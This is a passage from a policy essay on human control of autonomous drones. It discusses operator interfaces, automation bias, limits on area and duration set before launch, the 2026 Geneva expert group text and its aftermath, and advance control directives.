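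- Flying low rates 2, −2 and 1, so its score is 5×2 + 3×(−2) + 1×1 = 5.

The calculation favours flying high. The troops' safety has the largest weight but doesn't affect the result, because both options have the same safety rating. If flying low were rated 4 for safety, it would win 15 to 12. The answer looks precise but depends on a number that someone had to estimate. It also depends on how far ahead the software calculates, since a calculation that stops after a few hours leaves out villagers who turn against the mission the next month.

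Each of the other aids adds something the bars omit. A list of duties could remind the operator that some acts are forbidden even if they score well, though it would not settle which duty comes first when two conflict. The relational aid could show that destroying a hospital would also cut off a district's drinking water. But it needs reliable information about local people, which is scarce in a war, and collecting it intrudes on their privacy. The virtue aid relies on cases the operator knows from training, because a stranger's name on a screen would mean little to her.

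Health workers under time pressure did not even read short explanations, so putting all four views on one screen during a flight is unlikely to help. The views are more useful in briefings, when a team can go through them in turn, and in debriefings. During the flight, the operator mainly needs the facts that these discussions have taught her to look for.

### Advice, uncertainty and explanations

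An interface can show what the software has found or recommend an action, and this choice affects the operator's decisions. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and other people decided whether to call for medical help or the police in mental health emergencies. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged a description, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

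For a drone, this favours displaying "lorry, two people nearby, view partly blocked" over "strike". But wording the output as a description is not enough, because an operator with orders to attack hostile vehicles will read "hostile vehicle" as a recommendation.

Showing how uncertain the software is should also help, if the screen shows the right number. When a city has so many civilian lorries that about half of the lorries the software marks as military are civilian, a screen showing "99 per cent accurate" will mislead the operator. People tend to neglect how common something is when they judge such evidence, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) finds that software trained on unbalanced data can make this worse. A better display would show that about half of the lorries marked as military in this district are probably civilian, although someone would first have to estimate the traffic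 there.

The timing of contrary evidence also matters. Van der Waa and colleagues designed one explanation to show people about to go against the system's advice what they might have overlooked. In a weapon that recommends strikes, that would make it harder to reject a strike than to approve one. The operator should see evidence against a target, such as two children the camera recorded a minute earlier, when she is about to approve the strike.

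Explanations of the software's reasoning have had mixed results. Most of the students who saw that a program was using snow to recognise wolves stopped trusting it, but they had time to look at the explanation. The health professionals rated explanations as moderately useful and seldom read them during the task. One said that reading a single explanation would mean missing three other patients. Several suggested pictures instead of text. A highlight on the part of an image that led to a label is quicker to read, but it can be unreliable and does not show why that part mattered.

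Designers could also have the operator decide before she sees the advice, a common suggestion for countering automation bias. But in the simulated drone campaign, participants answered first and still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

Answering first did leave a record of people's initial judgements, which an army could use. If an operator judges a vehicle to be civilian and then changes her mind because of the software's label, the system could block the attack until a second person has looked at the picture without seeing that label. This would add time only when the operator's first judgement differs from the label. Designers could also show the advice only when it contradicts her judgement; *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tests this variant. She would have less to read, but the false confidence that comes from agreement would remain, because she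 would soon learn that no advice means the software's label matches hers.

### How many drones, and what training

All these measures take time, so their value depends on how many drones the operator supervises. Suppose each drone proposes a target every five minutes on average, at random moments, and she needs 30 seconds to check each one. Six drones would keep her busy only 60 per cent of the time, but the chance of another proposal arriving during any one check would be 45 per cent. With two drones, it would be 18 per cent.

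A fixed limit on drones per operator is too crude, because six drones over an empty sea may be easier to supervise than one over a busy road. It would be better to limit how often the operator receives attack proposals, and to make the other drones wait without attacking until she can review theirs. If the army lost too many targets that way, it could assign more operators. Testers would have to find the limit with the actual screen and task, since explanations or a second look add seconds to every check.

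Training with faulty advice is meant to teach operators that the software can be wrong, and in what ways. The case for it is mostly indirect. Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, and participants in the drone simulation received no feedback. But feedback alone may not be enough, since the students who played factory inspectors received it and still relied too little on the good machine. Trainees may need to see the pattern in the mistakes, for example that the software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles at dusk.

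Choosing how often the software should give wrong advice in training is also difficult. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, trainees get plenty of practice at catching mistakes, but they may learn to distrust software that is wrong once in 1,000 cases on operations. If mistakes are as rare in training as on operations, a trainee could finish the course without seeing one. An army could use frequent mistakes to teach people what to look for, tell them that the real rate is much lower, and later test them in long sessions where mistakes are rare.

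## Limits and orders set before launch

A clear screen and 12 seconds to study it help an operator only while she is in contact with her drone. If the enemy jams the link, or the drone never had one, people have to make all their decisions about a strike before launch. They can limit what the drone may attack, where and for how long, and give it conditional orders, such as turning away if its camera detects people near the target.

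Limits reduce the variety of situations the drone can meet, so a commander has a realistic chance of considering those situations beforehand. They don't make the software any better at telling one lorry from another.

### What each limit rules out

In its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS listed six things for states to limit: the types of target, the area, the duration, the number of engagements, the changes a weapon can make to its own mission parameters, and how long it stays active. Each limit deals with a different uncertainty.

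Limiting the type of target determines what the drone looks for. A commander who restricts it to tanks need not think about buses, except those the drone might mistake for tanks. Some targets also stay lawful for longer than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships, from objects that become objectives through their location, purpose or use. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to purely civilian use. The bus may look the same from the air in both uses. A tank seldom stops being a military object, but it can still be parked beside a clinic, so the type of target does not settle whether an attack is proportionate.

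Limiting the drone's area determines which houses, roads and friendly troops it could encounter. A commander can study one square kilometre in recent photographs. The limit works only if the drone can determine its position, which is doubtful when the enemy jams satellite navigation as well as the control link. Weapon fragments can also land outside the boundary, so the commander has to check the ground just beyond it.

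The limit on duration accounts for how much the area can change after the commander last saw it. His information is most accurate at launch and becomes less reliable with every minute.

A limit on engagements caps the total harm, which is especially useful because software tends to repeat its errors. If it mistakes a fruit farmer's lorry for a military one because of the nets above it, a drone with four bombs may attack all four of his lorries. A one-way drone can attack only once, but 20 of them can attack 20 times, so the limit has to cover the whole group. That may be hard in a network. The legal scholar Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and another part of the network may attack it, and that these roles can change with the circumstances.

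These limits are useless if the drone can change them. The draft therefore asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission, so that the drone is still following the orders the commander approved when it attacks. According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September 2026, Turkey understood the corresponding paragraph to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had authorised earlier. Navigation is fairly harmless, but self-protection could mean firing at whoever fires at the drone, in which case the commander would also have to consider that person a possible target.

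Under the draft, states should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. A drone without a link can meet only the second condition. Its timer ends the mission at a fixed moment, so a commander who changes his mind cannot end it sooner. The mechanism can also fail, as the drones found largely intact after the Zaporizhzhia attack suggest.

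### Ten minutes or five hours

Suppose a reconnaissance drone has found four military lorries in an orchard, where jamming prevents contact with any attack drone. The commander could have a one-way drone search the square kilometre around the orchard for ten minutes. Or he could have it search 100 square kilometres of the surrounding district for five hours, since military lorries use the roads there all day.

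In both cases, the same software mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a military one. Suppose also that, on average, one civilian lorry an hour arrives in every 10 square kilometres.

| What the commander wants to know | 1 km² for 10 minutes | 100 km² for 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| How much ground he must check for people who could be in the search area before the end | About 6.5 km² | About 3,000 km² |
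| How many civilian lorries are likely to arrive | Probably none (1 chance in 60 of one) | About 50 |
| How likely the software is to mistake at least one of them for a military lorry | About 1 in 6,000 | About 39% |

The first row is based on a walking speed of 5 kilometres an hour. People can walk about 800 metres in ten minutes, so the commander needs to know who is in the search area and within that distance of it. For five hours, that distance is 25 kilometres. In the last row, if N civilian lorries arrive on average, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − e^(−0.01N).

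Limiting either the area or the duration reduces the chance of a mistake. If the commander cut the area to one square kilometre but kept the five hours, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent. If he kept the 100 square kilometres but cut the time to ten minutes, it would be about 1.7 per cent.

The figures are rough. A drone that searches a whole district would miss many of the lorries, and it might find a real target first, so 39 per cent is an upper estimate. The calculation also assumes that arrivals grow in proportion to area, but through traffic depends more on the length of the border, which is only ten times greater for the larger area. If arrivals grew in proportion to border length, the expected number would differ by a factor of 300 instead of 3,000.

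The commander also has a different kind of knowledge on each mission. On the short mission he knows roughly where the explosion will be, so he can look at the farmhouse next to the orchard, estimate the harm and compare it with the value of destroying a lorry. On the long mission he may know how often the software makes mistakes, but he doesn't know whether the drone will strike on an empty road or outside a school. He would be approving a policy for the district without assessing any particular attack.

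Tight limits, however, make a drone less useful to an army. The short mission is possible only because someone had already found the lorries, and an army often wants a drone that searches because nobody has found the target yet. Under strict limits, reconnaissance drones again do much of the searching, and they can report to a person before anything attacks.

### The text adopted in Geneva

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The text that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 refers instead to "control and human judgement". Greece had preferred the earlier wording, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch, in its statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked for "human" to apply to both control and judgement. In the new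 word order, it clearly applies to judgement but not clearly to control, so an army could argue that software may exercise the control.

For drones out of contact, the more important change may be that people can exercise this control "directly or indirectly", as Italy's delegate described it the following week. The group's chair had raised this possibility earlier when he asked whether people could exercise judgement and control before a system selects and engages a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a record of the talks by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will. An army that sets limits and then loses contact can now say that it controls its drone indirectly.

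Delegates' statements, in a United Nations transcript of that later meeting, indicate what else changed.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome by 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use prohibited | Brazil said the text no longer recognised this prohibition |
| Changes to mission parameters by the weapon | No significant change without human intervention | France listed this limit among the missing elements |
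| Weapons that someone has modified | States should review significant modifications | The United States said the group had not agreed when and how to review them |
| Military objects | States should restrict use to these | The restriction had gone by the July 2026 draft |

A few hours before the adoption, Turkey was still interpreting a paragraph on the limit on mission parameters. It is unclear whether the delegations removed the limit that evening or kept a version that France thought insufficient. Brazil said the report still contained a baseline of measures for putting control into practice, while Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance.

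Brazil and Cuba also objected to the removal of references to predictability. Brazil said every earlier version had included them. The July draft required weapons to be "adequately predictable". The December draft does not use the word, but it calls for those responsible to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects adequately. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the group repeatedly considered such language without agreeing on it, and most national policies on military AI avoid the term.

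"Predictable" has several meanings, which is part of the difficulty. The commander who sends a drone on the five-hour search of the whole district can predict how many mistakes its software will make in 100 such missions, but he can't foresee even roughly what it will attack on this one or who will be nearby. The search is therefore predictable only in the first sense. The second sense is closer to the legal requirement, because he has to judge whether the harm from an attack would be excessive.

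The restriction to military objects was also worth keeping. In August, the Red Cross asked the group to restore it by limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The Red Cross also repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, including any that people trigger by their presence. It argued that such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and that police forces and armed groups might acquire them.

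An army could object that the restriction is too broad. A commander who saw soldiers load ammunition into a civilian lorry five minutes ago has good evidence that it is a lawful target, but the restriction would forbid him to send an autonomous drone after it. He may be able to use a piloted drone or another weapon instead, but perhaps not under heavy jamming. The restriction rules out such attacks to prevent the more common mistake of relying on outdated information. That seems justified for searches that last hours, but less clearly so for a ten-minute search.

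### The November decision

The report's elements are not binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, and the Red Cross had said the same of the July draft.

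At a review conference in November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the expert group works, had to decide what to do with the text. They can act only by consensus, and on 21 November they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, a legal news site, they instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

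Jurist attributes the failure to the United States as well as Russia. The United States favoured voluntary norms. In September it had welcomed the group's progress on the human role and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. In September it had said it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could even reduce harm.

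Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. A year later, more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots used a looser test and counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

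Singapore had warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out, which is a serious objection to negotiating without them. But under the consensus rule, those states can also block treaty negotiations within the convention, and Austria doubted that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle anything. Meanwhile, each government decides for itself how long its commanders may send a drone out, whether ten minutes or five hours.

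### Advance directives and human command

Limits set where a drone must stop. In 2023, Devitt proposed that commanders also write down in advance what an autonomous weapon may do in circumstances they expect. She calls this an advance control directive, modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which people state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

Devitt has two kinds of operation in mind. In one, events move too fast for anyone to think. In the other, they move so slowly that nobody could stay attentive throughout. In both, people can do their deliberating beforehand, when they have time for it. A directive for the orchard might read as follows:

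- Search this square kilometre from 14:10 to 14:20 and attack one lorry of the listed military types.
- Do not attack if the camera detects anyone within 60 metres of the lorry, or if trees or smoke hide the ground around it.
- If the drone loses track of its position, or finds no target by 14:20, land in the empty field to the north and disarm.

The commander would sign the directive and attach the photographs he relied on and the test results for that version of the software. This would make the tracing condition much easier to check, because investigators would know who approved the attack and what he knew. While writing the directive, he might also notice questions he had not considered, such as what the drone should do if a bus stops beside the lorry. He is not ready to launch the drone if he cannot answer them.

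The medical comparison has weaknesses. A patient who signs a directive accepts a risk to herself, whereas a commander imposes one on strangers. Her doctor can also ask her family what she would have wanted in a situation she did not foresee, but no one can guide a drone that is out of contact.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) objects to restricting autonomous systems for the sake of control and proposes that people command them instead. Armies work largely by command, and a general is responsible for the orders he gives his battalions even though he doesn't control their every move.

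But a general can rely on command because his subordinates understand orders. A lieutenant who finds the orchard full of fruit pickers knows that nobody wanted them dead, and the law requires him to refuse a plainly unlawful order. A drone has no such understanding to make up for a vague order, so its commander has to be far more specific and include the limits in the command. It would be reckless to order a drone to "attack military lorries in the district this afternoon", although the same order would be reasonable for a company of soldiers.

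### Control by designers and planners

Designers and planners, as well as commanders, make decisions before launch. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, holds that people can exercise control while developing a weapon, through its technical design and programming, and that they must maintain control at every stage of its life cycle. The argument is that a drone's behaviour in flight depends on settings and software that people chose, so those people share control of it. Designers decide whether the software has a category for civilians. Planners choose the search area and the target list, often before the commander sees either.

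Designers' choices influence every strike, but a designer who picked the training photographs three years ago knew nothing about the orchard. She can decide how the drone should treat people near a lorry in general, but she cannot judge whether destroying this lorry is worth the danger to this farmhouse. Someone who knows the place and the purpose of the attack has to do that. Design is therefore a necessary part of control but a poor substitute for the commander's judgement.

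If designers share control, they should also share the duties. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, find that the Geneva framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. They recommend continuous legal review of materially modified weapons, one of the subjects the expert group could not agree on.

In 2021, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum proposed a framework for checking whether human oversight covers the whole life of a weapon. It combines three periods (before, during and after deployment) with three layers: the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that supervise them. The table applies the framework to a drone that nobody can reach after launch.

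| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Engineers test the software and build in the limits | Software enforces the limits | Any surviving records show what it did |
| People working with it | The commander studies the area and signs the directive | Nobody can act | The unit finds out what the drone hit |
| Institutions | Lawyers review the weapon, and legislators cap its area and duration | Nobody can intervene | Investigators and parliaments ask for an explanation |

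Only the software has anything to do in the middle column, so the people in the other two columns have to do more than they would for a piloted drone. The "after" column is easy to neglect because a one-way drone sends nothing back. Unless the unit flies a reconnaissance drone over the orchard afterwards, it will not learn that the software attacked a farmer's lorry, and it may launch the next drone with the same fault. That check would let people control the series of attacks, though not any single attack after launch.

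### When civilians arrive after launch

Suppose a minibus full of fruit pickers stops beside the military lorries six minutes into the ten-minute search. The commander would want to call off the attack, but he has no way to contact the drone.

One objection to relying on limits set before launch is that control should come at the time of the attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the value of limits depends on how far ahead people set them. It said that to judge proportionality, the person using the weapon must weigh civilian harm against military advantage at the time of the specific attack, in surroundings that may be changing quickly.

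Defenders of advance control can reply that gunners face the same problem. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, and if a child runs into the road while the shell is in the air, they are not to blame as long as they took proper care before firing. Likewise, the commander's blame depends on whether he could reasonably expect the scene to stay much the same until the attack. If he could not, Roorda's rule applies and he must not choose this weapon. He can also order the drone to turn away if it detects people.

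The strength of this reply depends on how long the drone searches. As a rough example, suppose there is one chance in 20 that people will come to the lorries in any ten minutes, that those who come stay, and that the software fails to notice them one time in ten. If the drone attacks after a ten-minute search, there is a 5 per cent chance that people are there, and the order to turn away reduces the chance of hitting them to 0.5 per cent. After five hours, the chance that people are there is about 79 per cent, and the chance of hitting them is about 8 per cent even with the order. The comparison with artillery is therefore fair for the short search but not for the long one, because no artillery shell lands five hours after it is fired.

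The order to turn away also covers only what a camera can detect. If the two sides agree a ceasefire during the search, or the lorries start to carry wounded soldiers without any visible sign, no condition in the directive will stop the attack, and the time limit is the only protection. It leaves a drone dangerous for a few more minutes in one case and possibly for hours in the other.

Even very tight limits on area, duration and number of engagements deal only with change and error, and the Zaporizhzhia strike may have involved little of either. If the investigators are right, someone sent a one-way drone, which could attack only once, to a particular place such as that petrol station. The search area may have been tiny and the flight short. Those limits would not have prevented the attack, because a petrol station in a city is likely to have customers on any afternoon. A restriction to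 objects that are military by nature would have forbidden it, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not one.
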